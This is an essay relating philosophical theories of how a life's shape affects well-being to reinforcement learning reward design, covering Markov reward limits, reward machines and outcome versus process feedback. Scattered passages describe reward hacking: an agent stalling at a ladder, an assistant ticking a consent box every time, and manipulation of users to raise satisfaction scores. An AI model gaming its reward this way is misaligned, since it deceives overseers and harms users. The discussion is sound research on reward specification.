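Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, placed the important event after the person's death. They asked 68 students to rate 18 short life stories from 0 to 100. In one, Alex discovers a drug that cures a painful disease and enjoys the world's praise until he dies. Another version adds that, after his death, the drug is found to cause birth defects and to have done more harm than good. In a second pair of stories, a political activist named José dies in prison as a supposed traitor, and in one version his country later honours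 him as a hero.

| Story | Rating | Story ends at death | Story includes later event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | How good the life is | 86.0 | 57.9 |
| Alex | Total happiness in the life | 84.8 | 71.7 |
| José | How good the life is | 24.6 | 46.1 |
| José | Total happiness in the life | 30.0 | 38.8 |

The change in how good the lives seemed could reflect a considered view. On Kauppinen's account, for instance, it matters whether a person's work achieves its goal, even if the person never finds out. The change in happiness is harder to defend, because news that arrives after Alex's death can't affect how he felt. Rozin and Stellar suggest a halo effect, in which the overall impression of a life affects every other rating. Some students may also have failed to set aside facts Alex never knew, or may have taken "happiness" to mean something other than how he felt during his life.

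If a halo effect can shift a rating of happiness, it could also explain part of the change in how good the lives seemed. In Alex's story, the new ending involves serious harm to other people, so a student might rate his life lower without thinking that it went worse for Alex himself.

Rozin and Stellar also checked whether people were just judging lives as better when their stories were more engaging. They asked 38 other students how engaging each story was, and the answers had almost no correlation (0.06) with how good the first group had thought the lives were.

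### Two Benjamin Buttons

Experiments on endings don't explain why people prefer a life that improves throughout. Hersch and Weltman offer an explanation in *It's Not the Slope that Matters*. They compare two versions of F. Scott Fitzgerald's Benjamin Button, who is born old and grows younger. Forwards Button has 2 units of well-being in infancy, 5 in childhood, 10 in young adulthood, 15 in middle age and 20 in old age. Backwards Button lives through the same stages in the opposite order, so both lives total 52 units.

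Hersch and Weltman think the two lives could be equally good, and that people still have sensible reasons to feel drawn to the first. At any age, it is better to have good things ahead of you than bad ones, and better for the bad things in your life to be over. Forwards Button does better on both counts throughout his life.

People also want as good a life as they can get. Suppose that, after two stages, Backwards Button could exchange the rest of his life for the rest of Forwards Button's. His total would then be 20 + 15 + 10 + 15 + 20 = 80. If Forwards Button made the opposite exchange, he would get 2 + 5 + 10 + 5 + 2 = 24. So it always makes sense to want the rising future, but only because it adds more to the total. The life that totals 80 falls and then rises, so it has no overall upward slope.

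This explains well what someone would want partway through a life, but it works less well for a reader comparing two finished lives, where nothing is left to look forward to. Hersch and Weltman reply that looking back from a deathbed is still judging from one moment in a life. Their example of a view from outside time is the narrator of Ted Chiang's "Story of Your Life", who knows her future and accepts a path that ends in tragedy because of the good that comes before it.

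They also imagine a genie who offers to replace five years of past suffering with five happy years. It would be strange to refuse on the grounds that the change would flatten your life's upward slope. But this case and that of Chiang's narrator both involve a choice between a better total and a better shape. Someone who gives shape only a little weight would also choose the better total, so these cases don't show that shape counts for nothing when the totals are equal.

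The wish to have bad things behind us is also open to question. Hersch and Weltman note that the philosopher Derek Parfit found such attitudes to time hard to defend, so they may be explaining one doubtful preference by another. Even so, their argument makes the preference for an uphill life weaker evidence that the slope itself matters, because people could have that preference without valuing the slope.

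### Earned and unearned success

Velleman's example of a politician who could reach the same level of well-being by winning an election or a lottery is harder to explain away. Both versions of his life have the same total well-being, and at every moment they have equally good things ahead and equally bad things behind. None of Hersch and Weltman's explanations gives a reason to prefer the election, and neither does the peak-end pattern, because the peaks and endings match. Hersch and Weltman argue only against the claim that an upward slope is good in itself, and they point out that on Kauppinen's account, a rise due to sheer luck earns no credit.

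*A new well-being atomism* (2022) gives a separate answer to cases of this kind. It divides a person's well-being at a moment into three parts: what is good in the moment itself, such as pleasure; the present value of things in light of the past; and the value of what the person expects or could expect. Winning a Nobel Prize can therefore be worth a lot at the time, even to a winner who feels only numb surprise, because of the years of work behind it.

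As with Dorsey's Heisman winner, the past makes the moment of success worth more, so simply adding up the value of each moment can favour the election over the lottery. A step reward based on this account would need added memory of the politician's campaigns.

Bias could still affect responses to this case. People who admire the politician's persistence may, for that reason, rate his life as having gone better for him, much as a halo effect may have raised ratings of José's happiness. Matching the two lives moment by moment rules out an effect of the slope or the ending, but not an effect of admiration.

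### One choice, several reasons

Suppose a rater watches two paths with three steps each. She would score the steps of path A at 5, 9 and 4, and the steps of path B at 5, 4 and 9. The totals are equal, but she chooses B. She may believe that a good ending makes a path better. She may have meant to weigh every step equally but forgotten how good the middle of A was. Or she may expect B to continue as well as it ended.

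Her label is the same in each case, so it has the same effect on the reward model. With labels from a thousand more raters, the developer could estimate more precisely how often people choose B, but still wouldn't know why. If the developer treats the preference as a memory error and corrects for it, they may discard something people care about, but taking it at face value may train a customer-service assistant to end a frustrating call with a minute of pointless friendliness.

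Methods that add up step rewards assume that raters judge every step separately and add up the results accurately. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, say this assumption is based more on mathematical convenience than on psychological evidence, and warn that the peak-end pattern may make it false when raters watch videos. They also note that raters may respond to what the system nearly did or seems about to do, neither of which is in the video.

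### Finding out why

Replaying the paths can reveal whether a rater forgot something. Bewley and Lecue showed their videos side by side on an endless loop with no time limit, hoping to reduce the peak-end effect. To measure how much this helps, a developer could let some raters watch once and others as often as they like. If the preference for B is much weaker in the second group, poor memory probably caused much of it.

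A preference that persists after replay may still be a mistake. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people saw another person's discomfort ratings, supposedly made every five minutes. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, even though it only added five more minutes of discomfort. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation because there were so few numbers to remember.

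Asking about single moments can catch mistakes of this kind. A researcher could let the student choose between a towel and another half minute after 60 seconds in the cold water. A reader of one of Diener's wonderful lives could say whether it would be better for the person to die now or to have five more mildly pleasant years. Someone who chooses the extra years but rates the longer life as worse has a conflict to resolve. Readers of Alex's story could say how happy he felt on an ordinary day at 50. If readers who know about the birth defects give a lower answer than those who don't, the gap would help show how far the later news distorts their judgement of his feelings.

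A mismatch between the judgement of a whole life and the scores of its moments can't by itself count as an error, though, because holists such as Velleman deny that those scores determine how good the life is.

Developers could also show raters the pattern in their choices and ask whether they stand by it. One student in the cold-water experiment muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense," but Fletcher would stand by his. Asking raters for a reason and then testing it on a new case also helps. If the politician instead wins the election by luck, a rater who said that effort made his success worth more should lose the preference, while a rater who cares about endings should keep it.

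Reflection may not settle which preference to follow, though. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve their memory of a procedure, but that most who had been through both versions would rather repeat the longer one. Such patients know more about the procedures, but their choice depends on a faulty way of evaluating them. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, treats this as a moral problem for doctors, who could cause more pain and leave patients with a better opinion of the whole episode. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments create no serious ethical dilemma. A developer who asks for ratings only after a path has finished will miss objections that people would have made beforehand.

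## Which preferences about paths can a sum of step rewards express?

Suppose raters still prefer one path to another after replaying both and thinking it over. To train a system on that preference, a developer also needs a reward that can express it. Most reinforcement learning algorithms add up step rewards, so the simplest plan is to look for step rewards that give the path they prefer a higher total.

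Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which says that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward received at each step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is true of a preference exactly when it meets five conditions. Four are standard in the theory of rational choice. The fifth concerns time, and a bonus for improvement violates it.

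Suppose well-being rises through 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 over the five periods of one path, and falls through the same levels on another. Both paths total 250, but the first ends at 90 and the second at 10. If the state contains only the current level, and each period's reward is that level, the two paths tie.

### Four axioms that allow any view of paths

An AI system can rarely be sure which path its actions will produce. Bowling and colleagues therefore start with preferences between gambles over paths, such as a coin toss between the climb and the decline. The four standard axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

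1. Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
2. Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, however the coin is weighted.
4. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

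Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when each path can be given a utility, u, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The utility can depend on anything about the path. Someone who prefers the climb for its shape can satisfy all four axioms, and so can someone who cares only about the total.

Any such utility can be paid out in instalments:

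reward for a new step = u(path including the step) − u(path before the step)

If the reward for each step is the change in the utility of the path so far, the intermediate terms cancel and the rewards add up to the utility of the finished path. The reward hypothesis is therefore trivially true if a reward may depend on the whole past. Bowling and colleagues object that a system with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward. Critics also complain that path-dependent rewards can fit any behaviour. The harder question is when the reward for a step can depend on that step alone.

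### Putting the same step in front

The fifth axiom has the forbidding name of *temporal γ-indifference*. Take two possible continuations, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires this to multiply the difference between their utilities by a fixed number γ(t), between 0 and 1, which may depend on t but not on what follows:

u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Bowling and colleagues state the axiom without utilities, as a claim about which gambles are equally good:

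1/(1+γ) chance of (t, A), otherwise B ∼ 1/(1+γ) chance of (t, B), otherwise A

When γ is 1, this describes a fair coin toss between continuations A and B. The step t has to come before one of them, and the person doesn't mind which one it delays, even if A is much better than B.

A step reward follows in two lines. Let B be the empty path, with a utility of 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the single step t. Then:

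u(t, A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

Applying the same rule to the rest of the path gives

u = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …

This is a sum of step rewards with a discount that can vary from step to step. Conversely, any sum of this form satisfies all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues thus prove that a preference can be expressed this way if and only if it satisfies the axioms.

A bonus for improvement fails the test. Suppose the utility of a path is its total, plus every gain from one period to the next, minus every loss. Compare a continuation that goes 30, 50 with one that goes 90, 30, first alone and then after a period at 50:

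| Continuation | Utility alone | Utility after a period at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 50 | 80 + 20 = 100 | 130 − 20 + 20 = 130 |
| 90, 30 | 120 − 60 = 60 | 170 + 40 − 60 = 150 |

On its own, the improving continuation is better by 40. After a period at 50, it is worse by 20, because it now begins with a fall while the other continuation begins with a rise. The multiplier would have to be −½, but the axiom requires it to be at least 0. No step reward that depends only on the current level can therefore express this preference.

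### Order without memory

A sum of step rewards can still depend on order, because a discount weights early and late periods differently. With a constant discount factor of 0.9 per period, the climb is worth 10 + 27 + 40.5 + 51 + 59, or about 188, and the decline is worth about 222, so ordinary discounting favours the life that gets worse.

A multiplier above 1 favors the climb instead. At 1.1 per period, the climb scores about 328 and the decline about 282. Bowling and colleagues' theorem excludes such multipliers, but Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, allow them. They assume only that preferences between futures never depend on the past, and prove that each step needs two numbers, a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. A stronger assumption, which they call additivity, fixes the multiplier at 1 and leaves a plain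 sum. Slote explained his two politicians by the idea that goods count for more when they come late, and a multiplier above 1 can express that idea without any memory of earlier levels.

The multiplier also affects how much a long life is worth. Temkin (2009), in *Aggregation within lives*, argues that adding up value over time is often a deeply implausible way to value a life. One of his cases, which he traces to the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, is a single-life version of Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion. A long enough life that is barely worth living has a higher total than any excellent but shorter one. Here, 251 periods at level 1 have a higher total than either the climb or the decline. A multiplier of 0.9 avoids this, since even an endless life at level 1 is then worth no more than 10, but it ranks the decline above the climb. A multiplier of 1.1 corrects the order but makes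 the problem with long lives worse.

### Two right paths and two wrong ones

The refund example from the beginning shows that a step reward can fail even in a very simple case. Once the assistant has looked up the card, the state no longer records whether the customer asked for a refund or a replacement. Suppose looking up the card earns p if she asked for a refund and q if she asked for a replacement, while booking the refund earns x and arranging the replacement earns y.

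If she wanted a refund, booking one should score higher:

p + x > p + y, so x > y

If she wanted a replacement, arranging one should score higher:

q + y > q + x, so y > x

Both can't be true. A discount doesn't help, because it shrinks x and y without changing which is larger.

This is a version of the example in Abel, Dabney and colleagues' *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). In their version, an agent passes through two states, has the same two actions in each, and should use each action exactly once. Any step reward that makes both acceptable behaviours optimal makes the two unacceptable ones optimal too. They consider three ways of defining a task: a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours and a ranking of paths. For each, they prove that no step reward can express some tasks in some environments. In another of their examples, a robot on a grid may go in any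 of four directions but must keep to the one it picks. If the state is only the robot's position, no step reward makes those four behaviours better than all the others. If the state also includes the robot's first direction, the designer can penalise every departure from it.

These failures occur outside odd cases too. Abel and colleagues generated small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable behaviours for each setting they tested. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching step reward, and the share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. But random sets are a poor guide to what people want, so the experiment doesn't show how often developers will face this problem in real tasks.

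A developer can check whether step rewards can express a particular task. The total for a path is a sum of unknown step rewards, so each preference for one path over another becomes a linear inequality, like those for x and y above. Abel and colleagues give algorithms that either find rewards satisfying all the inequalities or show that none exist, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The check requires a full description of the environment, which is available for a small grid but not for conversations with customers. Some tasks also have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

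These results concern comparisons among several behaviours. A step reward is easy to write if a developer wants one specific behaviour that depends only on the current state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give +1 for the desired action in each state and −1 for any other. But a developer who could list the right action in every state would hardly need a learned reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, add that training in a complex environment seldom finds the best possible behaviour. The reward therefore has to rank imperfect behaviours correctly, which step rewards cannot always do.

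### When a bonus for improvement is really a bonus for the ending

The usual fix is to add memory to the state. The amount needed depends on the exact form of the preference, and two preferences that sound alike can require different amounts.

In the bonus that adds every gain and subtracts every loss, the levels in the middle cancel, as in the earlier formula for gains and losses. The climb gets 90 − 10 = +80, and the decline gets −80. The two Benjamin Buttons in *It's Not the Slope that Matters* get +18 and −18 in the same way.

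Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call a preference path-oblivious if it depends only on where a path starts and ends. They prove that the utility of a path is then a score for its final state minus the same score for its first state. In their examples, only the result counts in chess and freestyle swimming, while the whole performance counts in gymnastics and diving. A bonus for gains minus losses is path-oblivious, so it belongs with chess. If every path starts at the same level, as when an AI system always begins a task from the same position, this bonus ranks paths by their final level alone. It then matches the view that the end of a life has extra weight, and we can't tell which of the two views a rater holds from comparisons between such paths.

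Dropping the penalty for losses would make the reward depend on the middle of the path, but it would favour paths with setbacks. A detour that goes 10, 70, 30, 50, 90 has the same levels as the climb in a different order, so it has the same total and the same two ends. Its gains alone come to 60 + 20 + 40 = 120, compared with 80 for the climb. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to beat the previous day's time but doesn't mind getting slower. That runner's best plan is to slow down and speed up again, over and over.

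Suppose instead that losses count double:

climb: 80 − 2 × 0 = 80

detour: 120 − 2 × 40 = 40

This rule distinguishes two paths that have the same total, beginning and end, so no score on the final state could reproduce it. It also removes the incentive to go backwards, because each cycle now loses more reward than it gains.

Even so, a preference for improvement needs very little memory. If the state contains both the previous and current levels, the reward for each period can be the current level plus any gain since the previous period, or minus twice any loss. With five possible levels, and a blank for the previous level in the first period, the state has 30 possible values instead of five. Some papers define a step reward that takes the states before and after an action as inputs, so both levels are already available and the designer doesn't need to add memory. Whether a preference for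 improvement counts as "path-dependent" can therefore depend on how a step is defined.

### An ending that nobody sees coming

Extra weight on the end of a life seems to require a marker in the state that identifies the last period. If the last period counts twice, the climb then gets an extra 90 and the decline an extra 10. An evaluator who doesn't know when the path will end can manage without the marker by paying the bonus in instalments. The first period earns its own level as a bonus, each rise adds to this, and each fall takes some of it back:

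climb: 10 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 90

decline: 90 − 20 − 20 − 20 − 20 = 10

At every moment, the total bonus so far is correct for a path that stops there. Using the previous level therefore makes the end marker unnecessary.

The same approach works for Kauppinen's view that years of work can turn out to have been worth more because the project later succeeded. Rewards already given for those years can't be revised, but the reward at the moment of success can include the difference. If ten years each become worth 4 more, that reward is 40 higher. Without discounting, the total is the same as if the reward had been 4 higher in each of the ten years. The total therefore can't show whether the early years themselves became better, as Kauppinen believes, or only the life as a whole did, as Velleman believes.

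### One bit for "earned"

Suppose the climb describes a politician whose last rise, from 70 to 90, comes from winning an election after years of campaigning. In another version, he never campaigned and wins the same election by a fluke, but every level is the same. As with the election and the lottery, the designer can't tell the two versions apart from the levels alone and has to record another fact.

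One bit that records whether he campaigned is enough. The reward can then add a bonus of, say, 50 for winning an election when the bit is 1 and nothing extra when it is 0, so the earned success totals 300 and the fluke totals 250.

A *reward machine* is a general way to keep such records. It is a small diagram of nodes in which each event moves a marker from one node to another and gives a reward that depends on where the marker was. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, illustrate it with an agent that receives a reward of 10 for finding a treasure map. If the agent then hires a guide, finds the treasure and visits the second of two jewellers to sell it, it receives 25, 90 and 35. If it instead sells the map to the first jeweller and then visits the second, it receives 60 and 0. The visit to the second jeweller gives a different reward in each case because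 the marker is at a different node.

The politician needs a machine with two nodes. The marker starts at "has not campaigned" and moves to "has campaigned" when he campaigns. The machine gives the bonus for an election victory only if the marker is at the second node, and it never gives the bonus for a lottery win. A similar machine could record whether a customer has agreed to a refund. Another could record whether operators at a nuclear plant have carried out the steps of an emergency shutdown in the required order, which is one of Rens and Raskin's examples.

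To turn such a machine into an ordinary step reward, the designer pairs each state with the marker's current node and treats the pair as the new state. Rens and Raskin prove that every strategy has the same expected value in this enlarged problem as it had under the original path-dependent reward. The agent can also choose its best action from the current pair alone, so standard algorithms apply again. For this to work, the agent has to receive the node as well as the old state. An assistant that can't tell whether the customer agreed can't act differently in the two cases, even if the reward differs between them.

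### From theories of lives to rewards

The table summarizes these calculations, listing what each rule adds to the common total of 250. Bowling, Abel and their colleagues don't discuss lifetime well-being, and the philosophers don't write reward functions, so the matches between their work are derived here from simplified formulas and are not results from either literature.

| Rule, and the view it stands for | Climb: 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | Decline: 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | Detour: 10, 70, 30, 50, 90 | What the state needs besides the current level |
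|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (additive view) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Middle period counts twice (prime of life) | +50 | +50 | +30 | Age |
| Gains minus losses (improvement) | +80 | −80 | +80 | Previous level |
| Gains minus twice the losses (improvement, with setbacks worse) | +80 | −160 | +40 | Previous level |
| Last period counts twice (extra weight on the end) | +90 | +10 | +90 | End marker or previous level |
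| Bonus of 50 for earned success at the end (narrative) | +50 if earned | 0 | +50 if earned | One bit for "earned" |

Once the state contains the entry in the last column, every rule in the table becomes a sum of step rewards. How much two views differ philosophically is a poor guide to the memory they need. Fletcher rejects the idea that improvement matters in itself, yet a record of the previous level is enough for both his view and the one he rejects. The narrative view adds only a single bit, but that bit is much harder to obtain because someone has to judge whether the politician earned his success, whereas a program can copy the previous level.

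### What a record of the past can't supply

A sum of step rewards can express a preference that breaks only the fifth axiom if the state includes more memory. Aversion to risk is an example. Skalse and Abate describe someone who prefers a reliable total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. They prove that, with the discounts usual in practice, no second step reward can reproduce such an attitude by making large totals count for proportionately less. Whether the next gamble is worth taking can depend on how much reward the agent already has, so the state has to include a running total.

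Other preferences break one of the first four axioms, and memory doesn't help with those. Imagine a shop that wants its assistant to resolve as many requests as possible while committing procedural violations in no more than 5% of conversations. Assistant A resolves 60% of requests with violations in 5% of conversations. Assistant B resolves 80% with violations in 10%, so the shop chooses A. Now suppose that a very cautious assistant, which resolves 20% with no violations, handles half of the customers:

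| Half of customers go to the cautious assistant, half to | Requests resolved | Conversations with violations |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 40% | 2.5% |
| Assistant B | 50% | 5% |

Both combinations respect the limit, so the shop should now choose B. That violates independence, so no utility function on paths can represent the shop's preference, even one that considers the whole path. The limit applies to an average over many conversations, which no single conversation contains. Skalse and Abate prove that a single step reward can stand in for several separate ones only by adding them up with fixed weights. For the shop, this would mean giving violations a fixed negative weight, and a high enough rate of resolved requests would then always outweigh them.

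Skalse and Abate also consider instructions about what is possible, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". An agent can obey this without ever going back, so a record of what it did doesn't show whether it complied. In any one environment, a designer could list the states from which return is possible and penalise the rest, but no single step reward works in every environment. Bewley and Lecue point out that raters may respond to what a system nearly did. This raises a similar difficulty, because what nearly happened isn't part of the path either.

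However, a sum of step rewards can express most of the preferences about lives and refunds considered so far, as long as the state records the information those preferences depend on.

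## When is it enough to judge the result?

Adding memory to the state takes work, because someone has to decide which facts to record and how to obtain them. A developer can skip this work if a score on the final state already ranks the paths correctly. That is possible exactly when any two paths that the system could take to the same final state are equally good:

if A and B end in the same state, then U(A) = U(B)

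Here U is how good each path really is. If two paths end in the same state but have different values of U, an outcome-only reward still gives them the same number, which must be wrong for at least one of them. If paths that end in the same state always have the same U, the developer can use that shared value as the state's score.

Uesato and colleagues propose a looser rule, that outcome feedback tends to be appropriate when "a reliable and complete evaluation metric" exists, and process feedback otherwise. The main difficulty is completeness. The shop's database is a reliable record of refunds, but it leaves out the customer's answer. A task can pass this test in at least four ways, and for each there is a similar kind of task that fails.

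### Only the end matters

Scoring only the result is enough if everything before it matters only as a means to that result, as in Van Roy's example of a chess player who just wants to win. A chess coach playing against a pupil also wants the pupil to learn. Two of their games could end in the same checkmate and get the same score, even if the coach gave the pupil time to find good moves in one and rushed the pupil into mistakes in the other.

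Even if a player only wants a good result, the final board may not show what the result was. Van Roy's chess example leaves out draws. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time, but the board doesn't show how often a position has occurred. The reward therefore needs either a little memory of earlier positions or a final state that includes the official result.

When only the final outcome matters, also rewarding useful steps can do harm. Van Roy describes an experiment by Christiano and colleagues with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. People prefer clips in which the player gets closer to the key, and the learned reward treated the top of the ladder as valuable in itself. The trained agent climbed the ladder and stayed there.

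A small reward in the wrong place can cause this. In another of Van Roy's examples, an agent waits in a state worth 0, passes through a state worth −1, reaches a goal with a large reward and starts again. Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. Each round then takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward mistakenly gives the middle state 1 instead of −1, an agent collects 1 per step by staying there but only about 0.21 per step by completing rounds. Training therefore favours staying, even though the true reward for staying is −1 per step.

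### The final state keeps a trace

Some things that matter along the way also affect the final state. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine that Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase between it and the door. If the robot breaks the vase, it will still be broken at the end, so a reward that scores only the final state can penalise the breakage.

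The developer still has to know that Alice minds if the vase is broken. Shah and colleagues propose to infer this from the state of the room when the robot arrives. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. Their algorithm considers the past events that could have led to this state, and looks for the reward function that, if Alice was following it, would make this state most likely.

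For example, suppose Alice has a one in four chance of breaking the vase on each trip if she doesn't care about it, and never breaks it if she does. After ten trips, the chance that the vase is still intact is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%, if she doesn't care, and 100% if she does, so finding it intact is good evidence that she cares.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated rooms. The robot walked around the vase and avoided stepping on a toy train. In a room where it found apples in a basket, it picked more, although nobody had given it that task. It also used up a battery to keep the train running. Two methods that penalise changes to the room failed at this when the robot's instructions didn't mention the train. But the algorithm needed an exact model of how the rooms worked, and the researchers chose by hand which features it could use. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating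 the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues replaced both with learned models and reproduced a skill in a physics simulator from a single state.

The rooms also contain two near-misses, the first of which is a carpet. The room looks the same whether or not Alice walked on the carpet, so if she dislikes people walking on it, the final state doesn't show a breach. Similarly, the final state doesn't show whether the customer consented.

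The other is a vase in a part of the room where Alice had no reason to go. It would be intact whether or not she cared about it, so the algorithm gave it little value, and the robot broke it on the way to the door. The damage was visible in the final state, but the room had held no evidence that Alice would mind.

### No bad route is available

Judging the result is also enough when every way of getting a good result is acceptable and none is better than another. Uesato and colleagues mention programs that learn to lay out chips using measures such as power consumption and chip area. A program can try thousands of poor layouts in simulation without harming anyone, and only the final layout matters. Judging each step would require detailed expert knowledge of chip design.

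User-reported satisfaction, like power consumption, is a number that a program can read at the end, but one way to raise it is to manipulate the users.

Developers can sometimes remove the bad paths without relying on the reward. The shop's booking software could block every refund until the customer presses a button to confirm it. The assistant could then no longer book an unwanted refund, so the reward wouldn't need to account for consent. Having the assistant tick a box to say that the customer agreed would be a mistake, because an assistant rewarded only for the final entry could learn to tick it every time.

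Acceptable routes can still differ in quality. With the button in place, one assistant might finish in two messages and another might ask the same question five times. Both have the customer's permission, but she would prefer the first.

### The result contains the path

A mathematical proof is a result that includes the reasoning behind it. If someone writes the proof in Lean, a language for formal proofs, a program can check every step, so accepting the finished file means accepting the whole argument. A numerical answer includes none of the reasoning, which is how the model that calculated 12 face masks could be right despite a nonsensical step. A full written solution has the same problem if the reward depends only on its last line.

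Whether a finished proof shows enough of the path depends on what the judge cares about. A Lean file contains the argument but not how its author found it, so a student who copies a proof hands in the same file as one who worked it out. The difference matters a great deal to a teacher but not to a mathematician who needs the theorem. Uesato and colleagues similarly warn that a language model's written reasoning may not match the computation inside the network.

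### Does checking each step give better answers?

Researchers have compared outcome and process feedback most closely in mathematics. They measure correct answers, faulty steps, and how much labelling and training each kind of feedback needs. Even if outcome feedback did better on all of these measures, a shop would still have to decide whether its customers are entitled to a say in their refunds.

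In the early comparison described at the start, Uesato and colleagues found that a model trained only on final answers gave wrong answers about as often as one trained on worked solutions, but made more faulty steps. The final-answer model needed at most four tokens (words or parts of words) of human labelling per question, while the worked solutions took hundreds. The difference in faulty steps is uncertain, though, because raters often disagreed. If a step counts as faulty only when both raters say so, the rates are 7.9% for the final-answer model and 4.8% for the other. If one rater is enough, they are 31.7% and 18.0%.

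Reward models improved the results a lot. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a reward model helped choose among them. One reward model learned from whether final answers were correct, and another learned from people who marked the first major mistake in each solution. The table compares four versions that also used rewards during training.

| What the model started from | What training rewarded | Wrong final answers | Faulty steps among correct answers |
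|---|---|---|---|
| A few example solutions | Correct final answers, checked directly | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| A few example solutions | Scores from a reward model fitted to final answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Thousands of worked solutions | Scores from a reward model fitted to final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Thousands of worked solutions | Scores from a reward model fitted to judgements of steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

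The last two rows are almost the same, although one reward model was trained without human judgements of steps. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. The model could recognise sound steps because it read the whole solution, and they suspect this was easier for it than working out the answer. They also expect this to work unusually well in mathematics, since a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong.

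Lightman and colleagues found a clearer advantage for process feedback in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They used MATH, a much harder set of competition problems, and collected far more judgements of individual steps. With a reward model trained on these judgements, their system solved 78% of the test questions, according to *FindTheFlaws* (2025). *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome feedback at about 8%, which implies that the outcome version solved about 72%. Lightman and colleagues think the amount of labelling explains why Uesato and colleagues saw no such gap. In the Lightman data, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and process feedback did better only when the researchers added more step labels.

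Human judgements of steps are expensive, so later methods such as *Math-Shepherd* estimated the quality of steps from final answers. Others didn't score steps at all. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that learned mathematics and programming largely from rewards for correct results. R1 showed that a model could learn long chains of reasoning without anyone marking the steps. This doesn't contradict Lightman and colleagues, who used their reward model to assess finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

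### How much data can step labels save?

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) study the question mathematically. They suppose that a developer has recordings of many paths, each with H steps. One dataset has a reward for every step, while the other has only the total of the step rewards for each path. With only the totals, the developer can still look for step rewards that add up to them, and then train on those.

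This approach seems to need an enormous amount of data. Suppose each path has 20 steps and the recorded system chose between two actions at random each time. Any particular path then has a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so the best one is probably missing from the data. But each individual action appears in about half of the recordings. Jia and colleagues prove that, for totals, it is enough to cover the individual steps:

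error ≲ H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

The error is the gap between the estimated and true average total for a new behaviour. The number of recorded paths is n, and |R| is the number of reward functions considered. C measures how much more often the new behaviour visits any step than the recorded behaviour did, and is at most 2 in the example. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It implies that the data needed grows as a power of the number of steps, not exponentially.

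Learned rewards could be too high early in a path and too low later, so that the totals are right while the steps are wrong. Jia and colleagues show that the totals reveal such errors at states that the recordings visit often. Many different paths lead to such a state. If the early error varies from path to path, the later rewards can't cancel it every time, because they depend only on the state and not on how the system got there. Some of the totals will then be wrong.

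They also examine step scores based on the chance of eventual success, and prove that these can favour the wrong path. Suppose a model starts a problem with one of two methods, chosen at random. The standard method succeeds 60% of the time whatever the model does next. The unusual method has ten possible follow-ups, of which one always works and the others never do, and the model picks one at random. Adding up the chance of success after each step gives:

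standard method: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

unusual method with the right follow-up: 0.1 + 1 = 1.1

The standard method wins, although the other path is certain to succeed. The remedy is to reward each step for how much it changes the chance of success, which starts at 0.35:

standard method: 0.25 + 0 = 0.25

unusual method with the right follow-up: −0.25 + 0.9 = 0.65

This is the same idea as dividing a path's utility into rewards given along the way. Jia and colleagues prove that maximising such rewards also maximises the original reward.

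*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) calculates how much more data is needed when each path has only a total score instead of a label for every step. In the worst case, the number of paths needed grows with H⁴ rather than H³, where H is the number of steps in the task. For a task with 20 steps, the developer might therefore need about 20 times as much data.

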